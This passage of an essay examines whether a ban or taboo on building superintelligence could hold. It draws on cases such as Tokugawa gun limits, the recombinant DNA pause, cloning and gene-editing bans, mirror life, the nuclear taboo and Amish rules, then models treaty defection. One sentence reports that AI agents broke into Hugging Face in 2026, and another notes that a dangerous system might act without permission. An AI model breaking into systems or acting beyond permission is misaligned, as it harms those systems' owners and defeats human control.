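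In a passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, Perrin thought this episode could encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. Perrin also took it as proof that an economy without growth is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. In *a giant step back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Watt (1979) praised the storytelling but could not see how the episode proved the claim about growth.

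Historians of Japan reject the story itself. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) traced how the meaning of guns changed in peacetime, when villagers treated them mainly as farm tools. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects the findings of Japanese scholars, who have criticised Perrin since the 1980s for ignoring the archives. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly sought swords, because wearing a pair of them marked a man as a warrior. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, peasants kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and villagers there had 586 by 1836. Even the great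 peasant uprising of 1637–38, which Perrin treated as the turning point, did not lead to lasting disarmament. The local lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and the next lord returned them in 1639.

The Japanese largely gave up shooting one another. Enomoto describes a tacit agreement between lords and peasants that neither would fire on the other. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Lords held back partly because the shogunate punished them for shooting and partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. Villages also regulated their own guns. One village refused to renew a man's permission to have a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted.

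Gunmaking did decline. The shogunate restricted production and paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so that they would have no reason to sell guns on the side. The smiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only a small fraction of that number a year by 1700. Flintlocks, which were more advanced than matchlocks, had reached Japan by 1643 but never caught on. So Japan held back from making and improving guns for generations. This required little sacrifice, because the country was at peace, foreign powers mostly left it alone, and the shoguns had their own reasons for keeping rival lords short of weapons.

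In the nineteenth century these conditions disappeared. More peasants lost their land, and some joined gangs and acquired illegal guns. Between 1805 and 1839 the authorities issued a string of edicts against the gangs, while offering to register hidden guns without punishing their owners. Meanwhile, Western armies had kept improving their weapons. When Perry arrived in 1853, the shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the domains arm themselves, including some that had been its enemies. The shogunate fell about fifteen years later.

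Maas's essay lists a "250-year" Tokugawa ban on firearms, but there was no such ban. Sandberg has similar doubts about two other supposedly centuries-long cases. There is little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, and the Chinese bans on sea trade between 1371 and 1727 kept changing in purpose and severity. A long list of candidates is a good starting point for research, but these three cases show why its entries shouldn't count as evidence until historians have checked them.

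### How far the record goes

People have sometimes turned down a technology that worked and would have been profitable, and have kept refusing it for more than a generation. Italy had refused nuclear power for thirty-six years when AI Impacts described the case in 2023. Japan limited gunmaking for far longer, though there was much less temptation to break the limits.

Worldwide restraint is much rarer, and the clearest examples are cases where the incentive was weak. Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have worked simply because hardly anyone wants it. Nobody has used aerosols to cool the planet, but Korzekwa finds that unsurprising while the damage from warming is still fairly low. Research on the subject grew anyway, with the number of papers rising more than twentyfold within two years after the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by publishing on it in 2006. None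 of the cases that Maas, Grace or Sandberg discuss clearly shows the whole world holding back for a century despite a strong incentive to proceed.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Frontier AI still needs such facilities, but many people want it and no single authority controls it. Sandberg adds, "None of the bans have been watertight." An imperfect ban is tolerable for most technologies. Korzekwa observes that someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power plants about twice as bad as one, so a ban that prevents nine plants in ten removes most of the danger. But a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a global catastrophe, in which case a ban on AI that worked only as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would fail.

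## How taboos in modern biology formed and how well they hold

Many historical restraints were partly due to cost, politics or lack of interest. Biologists have held back more deliberately. Four times since 1974, they or their governments have tried to stop a technique that worked, or that they expected to work, because they thought using it would be dangerous or wrong. The pause on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, and the bar on cloning people has lasted nearly thirty years. The bar on editing the genes of future children has failed once. The bar on mirror life, a kind of organism nobody can yet make, is two years old.

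### The recombinant DNA pause

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms and get bacteria to copy the result. The biochemist Paul Berg and a few colleagues met at MIT in April 1974 because they feared that such a hybrid might escape and cause disease. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, printed in *Science* on 26 July, reported that frog genes had reproduced stably inside *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, and asked scientists everywhere to stop the experiments that looked most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were those that involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

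No law or penalty enforced the halt, and the condition for ending it was vague. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wanted it to last until people had tried to assess the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Everybody still observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the method and stood to gain a great deal by continuing their experiments.

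In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), notes that the technique had no practical uses yet but there was every reason to expect significant ones. The scientists let most of the work resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made such safeguards a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them in 1978, as the feared accidents failed to happen. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

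Universal compliance with the pause required little sacrifice, because few laboratories had the skill to do the work, the request came from the leaders of the field, and everyone expected to be back at work before long. The pause never became a taboo, because the scientists kept weighing risks and benefits throughout. Berg had doubts about it afterwards. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said the decision had been right "in that time and place", but did not know what the answer would be a second time.

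### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that its researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They removed the genetic material from an egg, fused the emptied egg with the adult cell and prompted it to divide. They got one live lamb from 277 of these reconstructed eggs. Anyone who tried this with people would have had to expect many miscarriages and sick babies, and many people found the idea of copying a person repugnant even if it could be made safe.

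Governments acted within a few years. The Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998, Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries passed bans. The United States never passed a federal ban, though several states passed their own.

Countries had been discussing a worldwide convention on human cloning since 2001, and UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports widespread agreement that reproductive cloning should be banned. The treaty failed because countries disagreed about whether to also forbid scientists from cloning embryos for research. The Bush administration pushed for a ban on all cloning, while Britain and others wanted to keep research cloning legal, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. The UN General Assembly instead adopted the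 nonbinding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* reports that the British delegate complained that the Assembly had missed its chance to outlaw reproductive cloning, the one thing everyone opposed.

The lack of a treaty seems to have made no difference. Nobody has documented the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company set up by a religious sect, announced one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the child.

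Biology alone can hardly explain the apparent absence of human clones. Chinese researchers announced two cloned macaques in 2018, and companies clone dogs, cats and horses commercially. Sandberg's explanation, that hardly anyone wants to clone a person, is probably most of the reason, since people who cannot conceive can use IVF and donated eggs or sperm. But some owners pay to clone a dead dog, and it would be odd if no grieving parent or vain billionaire had ever wanted to clone a person. Those few are presumably deterred by the law and by the disgrace that any doctor who helped them would face.

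### Heritable genome editing

Doctors already edit genes in patients' blood and liver cells, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that heritable editing means altering an egg, a sperm or an embryo and then starting a pregnancy, so that later generations may inherit the change. CRISPR, a gene-cutting tool dating from 2012, made heritable editing look feasible. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try it in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same two conditions for lifting its proposed ban.

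No one had the authority to enforce the declaration, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored it. In November 2018, three years after the declaration, he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. A court later disclosed a third edited baby. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

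The births led to more calls for restraint, though seldom for a permanent ban. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, proposed in *Nature* a global moratorium on clinical use. They suggested an initial period of perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself. In 2020 an international commission instead set out the conditions under which editing might become acceptable. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year halt. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes their estimate that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade".

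No global moratorium followed, so the restraint depends on national rules, which can be weak. In the United States, the main obstacle is a provision of roughly a hundred words, attached to Congress's spending bills every year for about a decade, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. If Congress left it out one year, companies could apply. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. The council is now consulting the public, and a national dialogue in October 2026 discussed whether the practice could ever become acceptable.

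Since 2025 companies have openly pursued heritable embryo editing. The first, according to NPR (2025), was Cathy Tie's Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics. Undark describes two more, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have since closed, though nobody forced them to. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, attributes the closures to money and internal conflict. Tie founded a successor, Origin Genomics, within months. By September 2026 it was testing its method on cells and hoping to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

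Federal law may not restrain these companies for long. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws to get round it, although Origin Genomics promises to comply with federal rules. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Another founder, Max Berry, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with enough funding "you could probably get this done" abroad in one to two years.

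Berry's timetable looks optimistic. Edited embryos are often mosaics, with different changes in different cells. A clinic can safely test only a few cells before implanting an embryo, so a clean result does not show that the rest are sound. A team at Columbia University, led by the biologist Dieter Egli, met this problem in 2026 using base editing, a newer method that cuts only one strand of the DNA. The team altered genes for cholesterol and haemoglobin in single-cell embryos that it never meant to implant. The surviving embryos had no large deletions, but most were mosaics, and when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA, the embryos stopped developing.

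Scientists argued mainly about whether the Columbia team should have done the work at all. The chemist Alexis Komor told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that the team might have broken it. If such an agreement existed, it had not stopped a laboratory in Oregon from editing embryos for years, and Chinese researchers had used base editing on embryos since 2017. Egli replied that the toxicity the team found was a reason not to use the method without a medical need.

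The restraint has weakened unevenly. Nobody has documented the birth of another gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's three. But respectable scientists once would not discuss making such babies as a business, and now founders pitch it to investors. People are weighing its pros and cons in public, which a real taboo would prevent. Support for relaxing the norm may also be wider than it seems. A journalist whose column the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2026 had heard from scientists who favour relaxing it but are too timid to say so. This is only one writer's correspondence, but if it is typical, part of the apparent consensus is fear of what colleagues would think, and that could disappear quickly once a few prominent people spoke out.

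### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked.

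In December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers set out this danger in *Science*. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary, Common Dreams reports. A 299-page technical report published alongside the article asked funders to commit to not supporting such work and scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). A treaty already forbids biological weapons, but it would not obviously stop a scientist with peaceful aims.

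The scientists had an advantage over Berg's group because what they wanted to prevent was still far off. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) put the ability to make mirror life at least a decade away. In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, researchers met again at Asilomar. Nearly a hundred scientists, funders and policymakers then signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. People who helped organise this effort wrote in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of making it. They have an interest in saying so, but no one seems to have publicly contradicted them.

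Governments have moved more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare for stronger official action. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for a list of dangerous kinds of biological research, and included the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy does not ban the work itself. It only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that no government had outlawed mirror-life research as of September 2026.

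Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Mirror proteins and peptides could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and even the people who raised the alarm want that research to continue. But a mirror cell would use some of the same parts. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board said in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of them, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could increase the number of people able to attempt a whole organism. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China synthesises mirror molecules, thinks a mirror organism "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu and others argue that a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature.

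Both sides have a point, and their disagreement reflects what philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. People can most easily control a technology while it is new, when they know least about what it will do. By the time they understand it, it may be too widespread to control. The opponents of mirror life have chosen to act early. If Zhu is right about how far off mirror life is, acting early does little harm as long as the ban covers only whole organisms. A ban on the components would do more harm, since it would also stop useful drugs.

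### What kept the restraints in place

Six conditions seem to have sustained these restraints, to different degrees. The entries below are judgements about heritable editing as of late 2026.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Reproductive cloning | Heritable editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | No | Yes | Only for treating disease | Yes |
| Acceptable substitutes | No | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | Embryo screening, for most couples | Mirror molecules without a mirror cell |
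| Few laboratories with the skill | Yes | Fairly few | No longer | Nobody can do it yet |
| Control by funders and journals | Strong | Moderate | Weakening | Strong over public money |
| Visible violations | Partly | Yes, by comparing DNA | Mostly if someone talks | Uncertain |
| Moral revulsion | Little | Strong | Weakening for disease | Mainly fear of disaster |

Four cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions contributes, especially since several of them tend to occur together. Still, comparing recombinant DNA with cloning suggests that demand matters. Control over the people who could break the recombinant DNA pause was excellent, but nearly every molecular biologist wanted to use the technique, so the pause lasted only as long as the alarm did. The bar on cloning has held without a treaty or an American federal law, but few people want a clone. Demand for more capable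 AI is much closer to demand for recombinant DNA than to demand for cloning.

Some of the conditions that supported the taboo on heritable editing have weakened. Public funders lost some control when private money arrived. For three decades Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but this did not stop the Columbia team, which got its money from a research institute in Prague, a foundation in New York, a Korean fund and the company Genomic Prediction. Journals lost some control too, since the team released its results as a preprint, which does not need a journal's approval. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and the related method of prime editing, forbids human germline use in its licences, and this is a useful obstacle for as long as companies need those patents.

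The skill has spread as well. Thousands of clinics offer IVF, and a co-founder of Preventive has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Violations are also easier to hide than they seem. The world learned about the twins because He Jiankui announced them, and about the third child from a court. An edited child looks like any other, so if the clinic and parents were discreet, they might never attract attention.

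Medical demand for embryo editing is small because couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and implant a healthy one. Editing helps them more than screening only when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of nineteen single-gene disorders which found that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, although a 2020 report by national academies estimated that there might be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. The small market has pushed some founders towards the use that people find most objectionable, even though a small market would normally protect a ban. Berry argued at Berkeley that since screening already deals with disease, the real purpose of editing is enhancement, such as taller or cleverer children. Screening is poorly suited to that,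 because parents can only choose among the embryos they have.

Revulsion at gene editing was probably never as strong as it looked. In a 2020 Pew survey of twenty countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would otherwise have, but majorities in sixteen also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. These answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that many people had not settled on a view.

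Another weakness is that scientists who argued against heritable editing relied heavily on the claim that it was not safe yet, which becomes less persuasive as the tools improve. Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organise all three international summits on the subject, told Undark that the technology is "definitely getting there". Opponents of cloning also cited safety, but many of them thought it wrong to copy a person at all, an objection that better laboratory technique does not answer. The 2015 declaration set a second condition, broad agreement in society, but nobody has worked out how to tell when it has been met.

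Almost all the supports that have weakened for the taboo on gene editing still hold for mirror life. NTI's *Risky Business* notes its "absence of practical benefit", and a project to build it would be complicated and expensive. The cost is the most likely of these to change. If it fell far enough for a small private group to try, funders would lose much of their influence, and governments would need to be able to detect violations. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes work that may make mirror organisms detectable. Detection might not be enough, though, because an escaped mirror bacterium could keep spreading after people knew about it, whereas cloning a baby produces only one child.

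None of these restraints has yet had to last long among people who inherited it. Opposition to mirror life dates from 2024 and the statement on heritable editing from 2015. The bar on human cloning is the oldest still in place, and it will be thirty years old in February 2027, counting from the announcement of Dolly. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, died in 2023, but many of the scientists and officials who reacted to the news are still working. Their successors, who will have better cloning methods, will decide whether to keep a rule they had no part in making.

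## Whether building advanced AI could become taboo

A taboo on building superintelligence appeals to people who want restraint to last, because people who hold a taboo don't weigh the benefits of breaking it against the penalties. Hardly anyone who refuses to eat human flesh has made that comparison. A taboo mostly needs parents and colleagues to pass it on, whereas a law needs enforcers, since a driver who keeps to the speed limit has usually thought about the fine. A policy based on calculation lasts only while the calculation supports it. For example, a government that stays out of a war because the expected losses are too high may reconsider if they fall.

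### What happens when somebody does the sum

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to trade it against ordinary goods such as money. In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and salaries. Their reactions were combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7. A director who chose the equipment after long thought scored 5.71. One who saved Johnny at once scored 1.51, but one who saved him after long thought scored 3.43, so readers objected to the hesitation even when Johnny got his liver. When the director instead had to choose which of two dying boys would get a single liver, readers thought better of him if he agonised.

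Communities also differ in what they hold sacred. In another of the experiments, students from campus political groups judged proposals to sell such things as votes, human organs and the right to adopt orphans. The proposals outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. A taboo on AI would therefore have to take hold among the people able to build it, not just among the general public.

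People also accept violations of a taboo more easily than their outrage suggests. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that they often do so once somebody redescribes the violation as a routine or tragic trade-off. Supporters of superintelligence could easily do this by saying that the choice is between the risk from AI and the lives of children whose diseases it might cure. The trade-off would then be between some lives and others, rather than between lives and money.

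### The norm against using nuclear weapons

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, America's most senior military officer, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, explains why this did not happen. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb worked for decades to make its use disgraceful. The Soviet Union helped out of self-interest, because the West relied more heavily on nuclear weapons. American governments resisted because they wanted to keep the option of using them. So campaigners can stigmatise a technology that the world's strongest state wants to use, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to stigmatise superintelligence.

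Tannenwald calls the prohibition on using nuclear weapons a taboo rather than just a norm, partly because people talk about it as a taboo and dread what would follow a violation. It also has a "bright line", since a state either has or hasn't used a nuclear weapon, and any use would change the world for everyone.

The nuclear taboo covers using the weapons but not building or owning them. Nine states own nuclear weapons, maintain them and train people to fire them without much disgrace. A treaty that also outlaws possession came into force in 2021, but none of the nine has joined. The equivalent norm for AI would let a country build a superintelligence as long as it never ran it. That makes little sense, because training a system involves running it, and a dangerous one might act without permission. A taboo on superintelligence would therefore have to cover building it.

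Survey experiments also cast some doubt on how deep the nuclear taboo goes. *Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and mainly cared whether it would work militarily. In July 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a news story modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), Iran attacks an American warship in the story, Congress declares war, and the president must either send troops to Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60% would have approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Some people would approve of a strike they did not prefer, though, and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*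 gives the share who preferred it as almost half.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the death tolls in a similar story. Researchers randomly assigned 2,957 American adults, recruited online in autumn 2024, to versions in which the United States would eventually win the ground war even without a nuclear strike. When the story gave no figure for American deaths, 13.8% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with half when it gave a figure of 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, the same change raised support from 14.8% to 35.9%.

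The same researchers then gave everyone a choice of two targets. Among people who had at first seen only the strike on 2 million, total support for a nuclear attack rose from 27.6% to 40% once a strike on 100,000 was also available. Many of them called the smaller strike the better option. An AI company could use this effect by offering a cautious superintelligence as the alternative to a rival's reckless one.

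Defenders of the taboo can reasonably reply that about 70% of all the choices in the 2024 surveys were still for the ground war, and that someone answering an online questionnaire carries no responsibility for the dead. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, argue that ordinary polls measure considered opinions, while these experiments measure emotional reactions to a simulated crisis. Leaders have also faced real crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. It is less clear how strong this evidence is. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models playing out nuclear crises, raises the problem of survivorship bias, since the only crises available to study are those that ended without nuclear use.

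The surveys make it hard to believe that public revulsion alone is holding leaders back. Deterrence and the leaders' own dread probably explain much of their restraint. If so, restraint on AI might survive shallow public support, as long as the few people who make the decisions were frightened enough.

A similar gap has already appeared with military AI. Italians surveyed for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) agreed very strongly, at 6.14 out of 7, that machines should never make life-or-death decisions without human control. Yet when asked about a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved, they rated its appropriateness at 4.65 out of 7, above the midpoint.

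### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI looks like a poor candidate for a taboo when judged by the conditions that have kept biologists from cloning people. The worst mismatch is demand. More than a billion people use AI, and the number is growing fast. The share of American adults who never use it in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). These people are using chatbots, not superintelligence, and in principle they could keep using chatbots while abhorring superintelligence. But people who find this year's model useful will probably want next year's, and it is hard to feel horror at a slightly better version of a tool that helps their children with homework.

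AI research is also easy to do unobserved, which makes shame less effective at discouraging it. A programmer can try out a new idea for training AI on a computer, while a doctor who wanted to clone a person would need eggs, a clinic, a surrogate mother and several discreet colleagues.

AI also lacks a clear line for a taboo to protect, because it improves by degrees and nobody knows which step would produce a superintelligence. A limit on training compute is precise, but people do not usually feel disgust at a number. The commandment in *Dune* against machines in the likeness of a human mind is much better suited to a taboo, but today's chatbots arguably break it already. Still, Tannenwald points out that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it, particularly against small warheads that threatened to blur it. Campaigners might create a similar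 line for AI, perhaps by stigmatising any system that designs its own successor without human involvement.

On the other hand, only a handful of companies can build frontier systems. That makes it fairly easy for everyone to watch everyone else, and a norm among a few hundred executives and senior researchers could matter more than one among millions of users. But small numbers could also make a taboo fragile. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives many violations because most of society still upholds it. There are so few states that one nuclear attack might legitimise others. After a single violation of a taboo on superintelligence, there might be no chance to restore it. Tannenwald also expects that some terrorists would relish breaking the nuclear taboo. A taboo on superintelligence would need a legal ban behind it to restrain people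 who did not share it.

A shocking accident could change attitudes a great deal, but it might not create a taboo by itself, just as Hiroshima did not create the nuclear taboo by itself. Stanford News reports that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing in August 1945, and it took seventy years for the share who thought it right to fall to 46%. An AI disaster might likewise lead at first to anger at one careless company, or to demands for better AI to defend against harmful AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the leading companies went on developing more capable models. A disaster that turned people against the technology itself would probably have to be much worse, while leaving enough of society intact for a taboo to form.

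### What Americans tell pollsters

Fear of AI is widespread. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When asked what American companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose to slow down.

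That is a large majority for caution, but it isn't a taboo. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, concludes from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI, not stop it. Even the 30% would stop only until somebody can check that the systems are safe, so they are still willing to consider building them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll also said promoting technological innovation should be a high priority for the government. Self-directed AI also isn't what people fear most. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

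The polls also cannot show how long the worry will last, or whether it would persist if restraint had serious drawbacks. Nobody asked respondents whether they would still want to stop if China were a year from building a superintelligence, or if one might cure their daughter. Answers in the nuclear experiments changed a lot when the drawbacks of restraint grew, and answers about AI probably would too.

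Another risk is that fear of AI becomes partisan. If only one side holds the taboo, the other side has a reason to break it. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

### How the Amish pass on a restraint

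The Amish show that a community can hand down limits on technology for generations. They are a Christian group of about 400,000 people, nearly all in North America. Most of their churches banned car ownership in the early twentieth century and still forbid it.

Each congregation of perhaps thirty families has an Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules for daily life. When a new device appears, some members often try it while the others watch how it affects family life and the congregation's independence from outsiders. The congregation then allows it, forbids it or finds a compromise. Many forbid telephones in the house but allow neighbours to share one in a shed, and many let members ride in cars but not own them. Members reaffirm the rules together twice a year, before communion. If a baptised member breaks them and will not repent, the others may shun that person, even at meals.

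The Amish openly discuss what each device is good for, so their restraint is closer to a permanent review backed by shame than to a taboo. It also works on the young, about 85% of whom choose baptism as adults.

The Amish example does not carry over to the whole world because the other 15% can leave. They get driving licences and become ordinary Americans, and the church replaces them because Amish families are large. If 85% stayed in every generation, only about 44% of the founders' descendants would still be Amish after five generations. Dissenters from a worldwide taboo on AI, some of them good programmers, would have nowhere to go and would remain under a rule they rejected.

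The Amish also depend on people who do not live as they do. They use modern hospitals, and the American armed forces defend them even though they refuse military service. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed them to end their children's schooling after eighth grade, which helps keep those children in the church. No rival has gained power over the Amish by owning tractors, because a much stronger state protects them. Humanity as a whole would have no such protector if someone broke a taboo on advanced AI.

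### A danger that nobody sees

If a taboo on superintelligence lasted fifty years without a disaster, people might well relax, as biologists did about recombinant DNA when the accidents they had feared didn't happen. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests that images of Hiroshima may help sustain the nuclear taboo, but people who want to ban superintelligence have no such images.

Strictly speaking, fifty years without a disaster should not reassure anybody if no one has built a superintelligence, because there would have been no disaster whether such a system would be deadly or harmless. Biologists, by contrast, had resumed their experiments and could see that nothing terrible came of them.

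However, small violations would be evidence about whether the limit is needed. Suppose someone thinks going past the limit is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that each step carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Five people each take a step in secret and nothing happens. If going past the limit were dangerous, there would have been a 59% chance of no catastrophe in five steps, so this person should lower their estimate that it is dangerous from 50% to 37%. That is still frightening, but most people would just conclude that the warnings had been wrong five times.

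A taboo is safer from this kind of erosion if, like the objection to cloning, it does not depend on a prediction of harm. Many Jews and Muslims avoid pork without believing it would make them ill. If people came to feel that building a mind to surpass humanity is wrong in itself, a run of harmless violations would not persuade them otherwise. Religious leaders could teach this view, and it could last a very long time.

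But good evidence would not change their minds either. To meet exit conditions like those in the Statement on Superintelligence, somebody would have to study the question and argue for lifting the ban, and in a society with a real taboo, that person would be treated like the hospital director who stopped to think about Johnny. The Amish avoid this problem by making review part of the rule, so nobody is disgraced for raising a question at the proper time. People could do the same with AI, say once every ten years. The ban's supporters would then have to win the argument again at each review, against opponents who had ten years to prepare.

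## Why a party to an AI treaty might defect

A treaty on superintelligence would have to hold even among governments that feel no taboo against building it. These governments would consider whether they could gain by defecting, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Their answer would depend heavily on what they expect superintelligence to do to whoever builds it.

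### Two sets of payoffs

In this example, only two states can build superintelligence, and they have agreed not to. The middle column below shows the scores that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses to represent the usual argument for racing. The right-hand column shows the scores if superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it.

| Outcome for one state | If the builder can control superintelligence | If superintelligence kills everyone |
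|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Both states race | 2 | 0 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because a state that fully trusts its rival still gains by racing.

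In the right-hand column, neither state gains by racing. Both want the same outcome and get it only if both hold back, so this is a coordination game. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think this column describes the real situation. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they call AI development "a race to suicide" and argue that any government that understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They think people who expect defection are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds, but they think the evidence points to far worse odds.

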